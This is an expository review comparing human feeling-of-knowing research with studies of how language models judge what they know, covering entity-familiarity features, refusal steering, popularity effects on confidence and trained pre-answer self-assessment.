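Whether an answer comes to mind is a useful sign of knowledge because people who have studied something mostly either remember it correctly or remember nothing. Suppose someone answers 100 questions with four options each, and has a feeling of knowing whenever any answer comes to mind, which happens for 50 of them. She guesses on the other 50 and gets about 25 percent right. If 40 of the answers that came to mind are correct, she will score 80 percent on the questions where she had the feeling. If only five are correct, and the wrong ones are among the options so that she picks them, she will score 10 percent on those questions, which is worse than guessing, even though she judged what she knew in the same way.

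We can therefore learn little about the source of a judgment from its accuracy on ordinary questions. A model's stated confidence could in principle do well at separating right answers from wrong ones just by following cues that happen to accompany right answers, without any check on the answers themselves.

### Deceptive questions and popular answers

A *deceptive item* is a question that brings more wrong answers to mind than right ones. "What is the capital of Australia?" is a standard example, because many people think of Sydney. In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) gave 36 students 95 general-knowledge questions, many of them deceptive. The students wrote down an answer if they had one. Whether or not they did, they estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options, on a scale from 25 to 100 percent. They later took the multiple-choice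 test.

For each question, Koriat measured the share of students who gave any answer and the share of those answers that were right. Fourteen students answered when asked to name the first Roman emperor, but none named Augustus. Only six answered when asked for Bob Dylan's original surname, and all six were correct.

Average estimates were 94.8 percent after a right answer, 84.2 percent after a wrong one and 59.1 percent after none, so they depended much more on having an answer than on whether it was right. Koriat also compared two sets of 37 questions that had nearly the same share of right answers but differed in how many students answered them. Among students who gave no answer, estimates were clearly higher for the questions that more students had answered. Recognition was 50.1 percent for those questions and 44.2 percent for the others, which was not a reliable difference. He infers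 that the questions more students answered bring more fragments to mind, even when no complete answer follows.

He then separated the 52 questions that students mostly got right when they answered from the 37 deceptive ones. On the first group, gamma between the estimates and recognition was 0.69, and the estimates were close to calibrated. On the deceptive questions, gamma was −0.05. When students were most sure they would recognize the answer to one of these, their estimates averaged 94.3 percent, but they picked the right option 30.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing.

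The same students used the same scale in the same session, so a general habit of overconfidence can't explain the difference. The difference also appeared on questions they had left blank, so it doesn't depend on students defending an answer they had already written down. For these blank questions, gamma was 0.50 in the first group and again −0.05 in the deceptive group.

Two results fit the accessibility account less well. First, Koriat expected a negative correlation on deceptive questions but found none in this experiment. He suggests that some students had good reasons for a strong feeling of knowing, such as having lived in Canberra. Second, the estimates were about ten points higher after right answers than after wrong ones, which could indicate some direct access. Koriat explains the difference by proposing that right answers come to mind more easily and that people take this ease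 as a sign of knowing. The 1993 experiments support this explanation, since correct letters came to mind faster. The 1995 experiment has no response times to compare, because students worked through printed booklets at their own pace.

Confidence in an answer already given can also track something other than whether the answer is correct. In a 1975 study, Koriat had people match English words with words from unrelated languages and rate their confidence in each match. They gave higher ratings to correct matches. But people did better than chance overall, which means the correct match also tended to be the popular one, so the ratings might only have tracked which match most people would choose.

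In 1976 he repeated the study with many items on which most people prefer the wrong translation. Confidence was still higher for correct choices on items that most people got right, but it was higher for incorrect choices on items that most people got wrong. Confidence followed the popular answer, and it had seemed to track the truth only because the popular answer was usually correct. Psychologists call this the *consensuality principle*. Xi and colleagues' probe has a similar weakness with wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

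### Familiarity first, then accessibility

Koriat and Levy-Sadot propose that cue familiarity and accessibility, which researchers at first treated as rival explanations, both affect the feeling of knowing, one after the other. A familiar question prompts people to search their memory, and what they find then raises or lowers the feeling. If the question is unfamiliar, people hardly search at all, so how much they could have found makes little difference.

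They got the idea from two questions about American universities. When a group of Israeli students was asked which state Yale is in, 42 percent gave an answer, naming nine different states, all wrong. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognizing the right state at 45 percent, but only 8 percent did recognize it. Another group was asked which state the College of William and Mary is in. Nobody answered, and the students rightly felt that they didn't know. Both questions have the same possible answers, but only the familiar name, Yale, led students to start considering states.

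To test this, Koriat and Levy-Sadot wrote questions in sets of four. A set might ask who composed *Swan Lake* and who choreographed it, then ask the same two questions about *The Legend of Joseph*, a much less famous ballet. People can name more composers than choreographers, so more potential answers can come to mind for the composer questions. In a preliminary study, people rated the familiarity of the familiar subjects 9.0 out of 10 and that of the unfamiliar ones 2.8. Within 40 seconds, they could name about seven members of the large categories, such as composers, and two members of the small ones, such as choreographers.

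Forty students then estimated their chance of recognizing each answer. The estimates averaged 49 percent for familiar subjects and 33 percent for unfamiliar ones. They also averaged 45 percent for large categories and 38 percent for small ones, even though having more candidates would seem to make the right one harder to find. Category size had a strong effect when the subject was familiar and only a slight one when it was not.

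The questions were not perfectly matched, because people in the preliminary study gave more correct answers for large categories. This mismatch is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the gap in correct answers was larger for the unfamiliar subjects, where category size had little effect on the estimates.

The same pattern appeared when people judged after a delay but not when they judged immediately, as one would expect if familiarity acts early and accessibility needs a search. In *Metamemory in a Familiar Place*, Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues (2016) assume that feelings of knowing depend on both familiarity and accessibility, and examine whether a person's surroundings also affect these feelings.

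### How good the judgments are, and compared with what

Feelings of knowing are informative, even though experimenters can fool people by making cues familiar without teaching the answers. Outside the laboratory, people usually become familiar with a topic by learning something about it. Even in Koriat's experiment, where he had deliberately filled the test with deceptive questions, all 36 students did better on questions where their feeling of knowing was above their own median. They recognized 68.3 percent of those answers and 43.1 percent of the others, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63. In the arithmetic experiment, where Schunn and colleagues tried to mislead people on only a quarter of the trials, gamma was 0.82 for multiplication and 0.87 for the invented operation.

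The experiments show that familiar cues and wrong fragments can strengthen the feeling of knowing, and that these cues can explain most of its accuracy. They do not entirely rule out direct access to the stored answer. A weak signal from that answer could still contribute, and the higher estimates after right answers are consistent with this.

Even accurate predictions need to be compared with a baseline, because people, like probes, can predict fairly well just by recognizing which questions are hard. In *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) therefore compared a person's own feeling of knowing with other people's typical feeling of knowing about the same question, and with the question's difficulty for people in general. Neither of these two predictors contains anything about that person, so if she has privileged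 access to her own memory, she should have information that they lack. Ashuach and colleagues apply the same logic to language models, with a second model in place of the other people.

Questions differ consistently in the feelings they produce. Koriat and Lieblich (1977) gave 56 people 62 definitions and asked for the word that fitted each one. Some definitions were reliably more likely than others to produce a tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person feels on the verge of recalling a word. The definitions also differed in how well they led people to the right word and, separately, in how strong an initial feeling of knowing they produced. Definitions with redundant information, for example, tended to inflate this feeling. The extra words gave people more to think about without helping them find the answer.

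### Judgments before and after an answer

The experiments so far have asked for judgments at three different moments, and people have different information at each.

| Judgment | When people make it | What they have to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Quick feeling of knowing | Before any deliberate search | Mainly the question |
| Feeling of knowing after failed recall | After a search without a complete answer | The question and whatever fragments came to mind |
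| Confidence | After giving an answer | The question, the answer and how easily it came |

Experiments on language models also mix judgments made before and after answering. Miao and Ungar's confidence-only prompt elicited a rating before the model had solved anything, while Qwen3-14B gave its 85 percent for York after choosing that answer. Evidence about one kind of judgment does not necessarily apply to the other, because the familiarity of the question might stop mattering once there is an answer to evaluate.

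*Cue familiarity and 'don't know' responding in episodic memory tasks* (Hanczakowski, Pasek and colleagues, 2013) reports seven experiments in which people first rated words for pleasantness, including half of the cues they would later see. In the first three, 96 Polish students then studied 60 critical word pairs for 2.5 seconds each. They tried to recall each target from its cue, then either picked from three options or answered "don't know". Across the series, priming the cues through the pleasantness ratings raised people's feelings of knowing before the choice and their confidence after it.

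Priming also made people less likely to answer "don't know" on the multiple-choice test. In the first three experiments, they gave that answer in 24, 33 and 29 percent of cases when the cues were familiar, compared with 30, 37 and 35 percent when the cues were unfamiliar. Better memory probably doesn't explain the difference, because earlier studies found no effect of this kind of priming on recall or recognition.

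Most of the additional answers were correct. Accuracy among the answers people chose to give was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar cues, at 82 percent for both in the first experiment, 85 and 86 percent in the second, and 81 and 83 percent in the third. In the first experiment, familiar cues led to about six more answers per hundred questions and about four more correct ones. The instructions had discouraged guessing, and with unfamiliar cues people seem to have held back some answers they would have got right.

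## Recognised names and popular answers: familiarity inside language models

A familiar cue makes people more willing to answer, even when they have learned nothing new about the answer. For the same thing to happen in a language model, its hidden states would have to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and that difference would have to change what the model does. There is good evidence that this difference affects whether some models refuse to answer, but much weaker evidence that it affects their confidence.

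### Directions for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) prompted three open models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest.

They then searched the hidden states with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, taken from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers train it to reproduce the hidden states with as few directions as possible, and many of the directions it learns turn out to match something a person can name. In symbols,

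$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j\, d_j$$

where $d_j$ is a direction, $a_j$ is how active it is for this token, and nearly all the $a_j$ are zero. Researchers call each direction, together with its activity, a *feature*.

Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature by subtracting the share of unknown entities on which it was active from the share of known ones. They kept the features whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest, so a feature that worked only for films would be excluded. The highest-scoring features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

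These features came from the version of the model trained only to predict text, but they also affected the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction to the chat model's hidden states, Gemma 2 2B refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also refused to answer about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction lowered refusals slightly. With this direction added, the model made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had declined to answer about when unaltered.

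The added vectors were about twice as long as a typical hidden state, so a different intervention gives better evidence of how the model normally works. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, refusals dropped sharply. The model therefore seems to depend on that direction when it refuses normally. The steering effects were similar but weaker in the two larger models.

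Recognition also affects how much the model retrieves. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and some of them fetch facts about a named entity. In Gemma 2 2B, these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction to a known name reduced this attention, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. This loosely resembles Koriat and Levy-Sadot's proposal that people search their memory properly only when the question is familiar.

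In an experiment that comes close to measuring stated confidence, Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given entity, yes or no. Without steering, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown entities. Steering the features that strongly control refusal moved the answer in the expected direction, but only slightly.

They also looked for features that differed between right and wrong answers in an older Gemma chat model, leaving out refusals. The best feature was active in ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. Its activation just before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. This is some evidence of an uncertainty signal that is not tied to recognizing names, although the feature may partly reflect which questions are hard.

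The names that appear most often in a model's training data are also the ones it has learned the most about, so the known and unknown entities differed in both familiarity and knowledge. Separating the two requires cases where a model recognizes the name but has not learned the answer.

### A refusal that recognition switches off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, March 2025) examines such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. It uses diagrams that estimate how strongly the model's active features promote or suppress one another and the next token.

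Michael Batkin is a made-up name. When the model is given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, it produces "Pickleball", a reasonable guess at the next word. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, its reply is an apology stating that it has no record of him. Researchers found a group of features behind this apology and labeled them "can't answer". Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activate this group, so refusing appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names also help activate it.

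When the question was about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive. Features specific to Jordan activated features for known entities and known answers, and these suppressed the "can't answer" features. The model then answered "Basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the activity of features inside the model. When they activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport (chess, in one case). When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes answered with words like "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the effects required activity far above the normal level. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

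In one example of a misfire, the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined to answer. For Karpathy, several of the known-answer features were active, though less than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer for Karpathy too.

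They tentatively suggest that the model recognized Karpathy's name, and that this switched off the refusal even though the model had no paper of his to name. Similarly, the familiar name "Yale" led Koriat and Levy-Sadot's students to propose states, all wrong.

The intervention supports only part of this explanation. Suppressing the known-answer features also made the model hesitate about Michael Jordan, whose sport it could otherwise name correctly. This shows that the features hold back refusals in general, but not that they were active for the wrong reason in Karpathy's case. Showing that would require many pairs of equally famous people, where the model can correctly state the requested fact about only one person in each pair. Equal activity for both people would mean the features track the name, while weaker activity where the fact was missing would mean they contain some information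 about the answer.

### Models that answer by default

Not every model refuses by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, from November 2026, describes Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters that answers by default. Of 784 questions, the model got 235 right and 402 wrong, and refused 147. All 147 refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all opened with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". On the 153 obscure questions about earlier facts, the model never refused and got about two thirds wrong.

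A sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features gave consistent results. One feature was active in every refusal, and shifting hidden states along its direction made the next token the start of a refusal for all 30 wrong answers tested. No comparable feature marked the wrong answers, which differed from refusals mainly in topic and phrasing. The paper concludes that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer unless something triggers a refusal, such as a recent date in the question.

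The obscure questions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A typical question is who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. The Academy Awards are very familiar, so a model built like Claude 3.5 Haiku might also answer this question, and get it wrong for the same reason that Haiku got the Karpathy question wrong. The lack of a feature for wrong answers is not conclusive either, because the autoencoder accounted for only about half of the variation in the hidden states.

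Invented names make a better test. Brzezinka (2026) used them in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asking four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A linear probe on the hidden state before the answer distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Yet the models still described invented athletes. Their 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of whom were invented, included only two refusals and one hedge.

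Brzezinka also found that a model can register a name as familiar without describing the person correctly. The smallest model's hidden states distinguished famous athletes from invented ones about as well as the largest model's did. But the smallest model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, while the largest did so for 19. The grading was harsh and marked some answers wrong because they were cut off. Under a more lenient rule, the counts were 6 and 33. In a typical error, the model identified the person correctly but added a false achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Probes distinguished famous names from invented ones much more reliably than they distinguished right answers about famous athletes from wrong ones.

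*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a second study of twelve models, found only one, Gemma-4-12B, that refused without intervention. Steering it one way along a single familiarity direction raised its refusals about well-known names from 24 to 100 percent, and steering it the opposite way lowered its refusals about unknown names from 73 percent to zero. But hidden states in later layers predicted which unknown names the model would refuse to answer about, while the familiarity score did not, so familiarity and the decision to refuse are at least partly separate.

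Training after the model has learned to predict text probably connects them. Llama 3.2 3B refused 475 of the 487 questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly, while Qwen3-1.7B refused only about a third. Meta included a training stage that taught Llama 3 to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly, and Google trained Gemma 2 on examples that encourage refusals. The Qwen3 technical report describes no such stage.

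When Qwen3-1.7B was steered away from refusal at the strongest setting, it gave wrong answers to 77 percent of the questions it had refused, while most of its correct answers to other questions stayed correct. It had therefore mostly lacked the answers to the questions it refused. This also limits what can be inferred from a model's willingness to answer. An answer is a sign that the model recognized something in the question if it refuses by default, but may not show even that if it answers by default.

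### Confidence in popular wrong answers

Models acquire familiarity from text, so the names that appear most often in their training data should be the most familiar. Brzezinka tested this with 1,200 real Polish people and cities, ranked by Wikipedia page views. A probe trained to tell real names from invented ones also gave higher scores to more popular names, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57 in models trained heavily on Polish, and at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. Two of the Polish models were made by training existing models further on Polish text, and their correlations were 0.28 and 0.36, compared with 0.10 and 0.19 before that training.

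In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested whether popularity is also associated with confidence. They used about 26,000 questions about who directed a film, who performed a song, or where a basketball player was born. The six models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, three sizes of Qwen2.5 up to 32 billion parameters, and a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. They measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer.

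The researchers could not see the models' training data, so they used outside sources to measure popularity. For a single entity, they counted the Wikipedia pages in different languages linked to its entry in the Wikidata database. For a question and an answer together, they counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both, such as articles that mention both a song and a singer. This second measure is called *co-occurrence*.

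ChatGPT's wrong answers followed a pattern. Depending on the question set, roughly 40 to 70 percent of them were more popular than the right answers, and 20 to 40 percent co-occurred more often with the subject of the question. Asked who directed a film, for instance, a model might name a better-known director or the film's producer.

The three measures overlap, because a famous song will tend to have a famous singer and many articles that mention them both. Ni and colleagues therefore used partial correlations, which estimate how two quantities are related once a third has been taken into account. With one such third quantity $z$, the formula is

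$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If confidence, co-occurrence and the answer's popularity all had pairwise correlations of 0.5, the partial correlation between confidence and co-occurrence, controlling for popularity, would be 0.33. Ni and colleagues computed this partial correlation on ranks and controlled for both of the other measures. Among wrong answers only, the results varied across models.

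| Questions | Co-occurrence of question and answer | Popularity of the question's subject | Popularity of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (six models) | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.11 to 0.31 |
| Songs (six models) | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.01 to 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.21 |
| Basketball players (three models) | −0.10 to 0.04 | 0.16 to 0.17 | −0.10 to 0.10 |

The correlation with co-occurrence is highest for ChatGPT on songs, at 0.66. For most of the other models it is modest, between 0.14 and 0.27. The correlation does not shrink from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest.

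The pattern disappears for basketball players. Ni and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, because Wikipedia articles rarely mention a player together with a city. In ChatGPT's wrong answers, the player and city appeared together in a median of one article. With so little variation, a real effect would be hard to detect, so the result is at most weak evidence against the pattern.

The column for the question's subject is the closest counterpart to cue familiarity in the human experiments, and its values are small. Confidence was much more strongly related to the link between the question and the particular answer, which is closer to Koriat's accessibility. This comparison may somewhat understate the role of cue familiarity. A famous song appears in more articles, so controlling for co-occurrence also removes part of any effect of the song's own fame. Ni and colleagues also measured confidence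 in a finished answer, and cue familiarity might matter more for a judgment made before answering.

Co-occurrence is usually a useful cue. ChatGPT's correct answers about songs appeared with the song in a median of 17 articles, compared with 4.5 for its wrong answers. Adding co-occurrence to token-probability confidence raised the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877, averaged over the models and question sets. But co-occurrence will mislead on questions like Koriat's deceptive ones, where a wrong answer is more strongly linked to the question than the right answer is.

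### Popular options in multiple-choice questions

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, report what looks like a larger effect. They tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and grouped the models' answers by how popular the chosen option was. Confidence, measured as the probability of the chosen letter, stayed between about 0.54 and 0.59 in every group. Accuracy was 0.45 for the least popular choices and 0.03 for the most popular.

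Most of this fall follows from how they built the questions. For each of 12,210 questions, they had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers of varying popularity. They scored every option by its Wikipedia page views and assembled six versions of each question with different wrong options. The confidence and accuracy figures come from a version in which all three wrong options are more popular than the right one. Popularity is scored relative to the other options in the same question, so the most popular option always scores 1, and in this version it is always wrong.

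Suppose the right answer has a popularity score of 0.4 and the wrong ones score 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Someone guessing blindly would be right every time she picked an option of medium popularity and wrong every time she picked a very popular one. Accuracy in the study was highest for choices of medium popularity, at about 0.57. Using wrong options that are more popular than the right one also explains why 99.8 percent of the errors in one check were choices more popular than the right answer.

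Across versions of the same questions, popular wrong options did not make the open models less accurate overall. Averaged over all the models and question sets, accuracy was 42.5 percent with randomly chosen wrong options, 43.8 percent when they were all more popular than the right answer, and 43.3 percent in a version meant to make them all less popular. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question.

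They also point out that about 29 percent of the errors with popular wrong options were on questions that the same model got right with unpopular ones. But since average accuracy was nearly the same in both versions, about as many questions must have changed in the opposite direction. On one set of 874 questions, making the wrong options more popular did lower the accuracy of two commercial models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 65.1 to 58.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8 to 55.4 percent.

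The flat confidence is still a failure of discrimination, because the models were about as confident in choices that were almost always wrong as in the rest. But it is not evidence that popularity raises confidence. On the largest set of questions, 21 of the 22 models were less confident in more popular choices when the wrong options were all popular, with correlations between popularity and confidence as low as −0.39. When the wrong options were chosen at random, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.05.

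### What a correlation with popularity cannot prove

The best evidence that confidence follows familiarity is the correlation Ni and colleagues found among wrong answers about films and songs, but it has more than one explanation. Training on text raises the probability of words that often appear together, so if a singer's name often appears near a song's title, a model will give that name a high probability when asked about the song. Token-probability confidence is that same probability, so the correlation could arise without any separate judgment of how familiar the question or the answer is. Stated confidence is the closest counterpart to people's feeling of knowing, and Ni and colleagues did not report how it varies with popularity.

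Grading errors could also produce part of the correlation. Ni and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the expected name. A correct answer that used another spelling, or named the second of a song's two performers, would count as wrong while having high confidence and high co-occurrence.

Popularity may also be a common cause of familiarity and accuracy. The more text about someone a model is trained on, the more familiar the name becomes and the more facts the model learns. In Brzezinka's data, the share of correct answers from the 11-billion-parameter Polish model rose from 6 percent for the least popular tenth of names to 68 percent for the most popular tenth, and the familiarity score rose as well. The score still helped predict errors after he controlled for page views and type of entity. But page views are only a rough measure of how much training text covers someone,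 so controlling for them would not remove all of the effect of popularity.

Separating these explanations takes an experiment like Schwartz and Metcalfe's with primed cues, but with a model's stated confidence as the judgment.

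## Changing a model's feeling of knowing by changing the words around a question

In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the closest thing so far to a priming experiment on a language model. They put different text before the same trivia questions and measured how strongly the model judged beforehand that it could answer correctly, and how often it did.

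### A yes-or-no judgment before the answer

The judgment is the model's reply to "Can you answer this question correctly?" Fu and colleagues looked up the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as replies to a question $q$, and combined them into a score:

$$J(q) = \frac{P(\text{yes}\mid q)}{P(\text{yes}\mid q) + P(\text{no}\mid q)}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, $J$ is 0.75. The model makes this judgment before it answers, so $J$ corresponds to a person's feeling of knowing.

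The context experiment used a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Fu and colleagues had trained to make the judgment in three stages. First, they taught the model new facts. They sampled its responses to 5,000 trivia questions, replaced the wrong answers with right ones and trained it only on the words of the answer, saving copies of the model as it learned. Second, they trained a separate set of added weights to predict which questions each saved copy would answer correctly. Third, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for judging correctly and then either answering or explaining why it couldn't. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of $J$ rose from 0.688 in the original model to 0.770 after the second stage and 0.809 after the third. Accuracy rose only from 67.2 percent before training to 69.2 percent after it.

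### Related, unrelated and false text

In the context experiment, Fu and colleagues put a few words or sentences before each of 1,460 questions, leaving out any text that contained the right answer. A positive value in the last column below means the model was overconfident on average.

| Text before the question | Average $J$ | Accuracy | $J$ minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 0.408 | +0.191 |
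| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 0.424 | −0.240 |
| Related words | 0.674 | 0.478 | +0.196 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | 0.436 | −0.138 |
| Correct related sentences | 0.677 | 0.510 | +0.167 |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.772 | 0.397 | +0.375 |

Unrelated words cut $J$ by more than two thirds, although the model answered slightly more questions correctly with them than without. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) found that even meaningless made-up words flip a small fraction of a model's answers, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so average accuracy can stay about the same while individual answers change. But flips that cancel out can't justify the fall in $J$, because if $J$ had changed with them, its average would also have stayed about the same.

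Related words raised $J$ by 0.075, but they also raised accuracy by 0.070, so the model was no more overconfident than before. By contrast, Schwartz and Metcalfe's primed cues raised people's feelings of knowing without improving recall. Fu and colleagues emphasize the 0.490 difference in $J$ between related and unrelated words, but most of that difference comes from the unrelated words lowering $J$.

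The incorrect sentences are better evidence that $J$ can rise without good reason. They raised $J$ by 0.173 while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. They also raised it more than correct sentences did, even though the model answered 51 percent of questions correctly after correct sentences and 40 percent after incorrect ones.

The filter may help explain this, because it let through no text that contained the right answer. A correct sentence could therefore give only related information, while an incorrect one could name a wrong answer. If many did, they gave the model a complete candidate answer, much as wrong letters strengthened the feeling of knowing in Koriat's experiment. The effect would then be closer to accessibility than to cue familiarity.

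The model may also have treated the added text as a source it was supposed to answer from. Replying "no" after unrelated words and "yes" after a sentence that seems to contain an answer would then make sense. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this. When they added ten unhelpful documents to each question, the refusal rate of an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.7 to 36.3 percent. It refused about 36 percent of the questions it should have been able to answer, compared with none before. The documents resembled the question in wording and meaning, so a lack of familiar terms is an unlikely cause. However, the model's answers also became less accurate, so some of the extra refusals were justified.

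### Questions the model always got wrong

Fu and colleagues also tested whether $J$ follows answer consistency when accuracy can't vary. They sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 questions and kept the 1,149 for which all 16 were wrong. For each of these questions, they counted how many of the 16 answers matched the most common one.

$J$ averaged 0.41 on the 840 questions where at most about a fifth of the answers agreed. It rose steadily with agreement, and averaged 0.81 on the 31 questions where more than about four fifths agreed. This resembles Koriat's consensuality principle, in which people's confidence follows the popular answer even when that answer is wrong. It also fits the model's training. A model's consistent answers are usually right, so training it to predict correctness would also teach it to rely on consistency.

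The relationship is modest, with a rank correlation of 0.24, and the highest average is based on few questions. Grading errors could inflate the relationship, as they could in Ni and colleagues' study of popularity. The researchers also did not change the consistency of the answers. Some questions allow only a few plausible answers, which could raise both consistency and $J$.

Adding material can make $J$ better at separating problems the model solves from those it gets wrong, rather than just raising it. Fu and colleagues tested this on 440 competition mathematics problems by showing the model increasing portions of its own solution before asking for the judgment. The AUROC was 0.60 with the problem alone, 0.74 with three quarters of the solution and 0.91 with all of it. With the problem alone, the average $J$ was 0.05 higher for problems the model solved than for those it got wrong. With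 the full solution, it was 0.32 higher. The largest improvement came with the last quarter, which normally includes the final answer, so by then the judgment is closer to confidence in an answer than to a feeling of knowing.

### What an untrained model would show

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the context and consistency tests on a matching model without judgment training, so they can't tell whether the training created the sensitivity to these cues or preserved sensitivity the model already had. They use "feeling of knowing" only for the model's behavior, and say their results do not validate Koriat's account as a description of how the model works.

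The missing comparison matters because training can change a model's self-assessment a great deal. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 for untrained models' stated confidence and 0.73 for trained models' estimates, although the method of reading confidence also changed.

Other experiments suggest that models without this training also respond more to whether text is relevant than to whether it is true. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked four open models to rate how confident they were of answering a trivia question, from 0 to 100, before they answered it. On average, the rating was higher with a correct passage than with an irrelevant one for 79 percent of questions, but higher with a correct passage than with a falsified one for only 21 percent. Equal ratings counted as failures,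 so many of the remaining cases may be ties. Even so, the ratings mostly did not reflect the difference in the models' accuracy, which was 82 to 89 percent with correct passages and 30 to 36 percent with falsified ones.

Token-level probabilities can mislead in the same way. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) gave three models, including Qwen2.5-7B, false passages about questions the models had mostly answered correctly. When the passages led the models to answer incorrectly, an uncertainty measure computed from the models' output scores stayed low.

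These studies don't replace the control, because their correct passages usually contained the answer and their false passages lowered accuracy much more than Fu and colleagues' sentences did. The effect of unhelpful text may also depend on when the model makes the judgment. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a model gave the same partial solutions higher confidence on average when other context surrounded the problem than when it appeared alone.

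The control would give the original Qwen2.5-7B the same 1,460 questions with the same added text. Its $J$ already predicts correctness to some extent, so the added text could disturb that judgment. If $J$ again fell after unrelated words and rose after false sentences, the sensitivity would have to come from the model's ordinary training, and the cue explanation could apply to models in general use. If $J$ followed accuracy instead, the effect would be a by-product of the judgment training and would do little to explain why ordinary models are overconfident.

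Neither result would show whether the model is responding to familiarity or treating the text as a source. An experiment could test this by mentioning the subject of the question in an earlier, unrelated task, as Schwartz and Metcalfe did with their pleasantness ratings, and checking that accuracy stays the same.

### Teaching new facts without teaching the judgment

In the other half of their design, Schwartz and Metcalfe strengthened people's memory for the answers without making the cues more familiar. The closest counterpart is to teach a model new answers and test whether its judgment of what it knows changes to match. Fu and colleagues trained seven models on trivia questions and answers in the usual way, without training them to judge what they knew, and tested them on other trivia questions.

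| Model | Accuracy before and after | AUROC of $J$ before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20%, 22% | 0.519, 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35%, 41% | 0.529, 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39%, 51% | 0.739, 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53%, 60% | 0.724, 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66%, 72% | 0.762, 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68%, 72% | 0.819, 0.793 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74%, 76% | 0.672, 0.634 |

Accuracy rose in all seven models, but discrimination fell in six. The two smallest models had almost no discrimination to begin with, and only the 3-billion-parameter model had a large drop. The other three drops are small enough that they might not recur if the training were repeated. In a second set of runs, though, Qwen2.5-7B's discrimination dropped much further, from 0.735 to 0.592, while the 14-billion-parameter model's again improved slightly.

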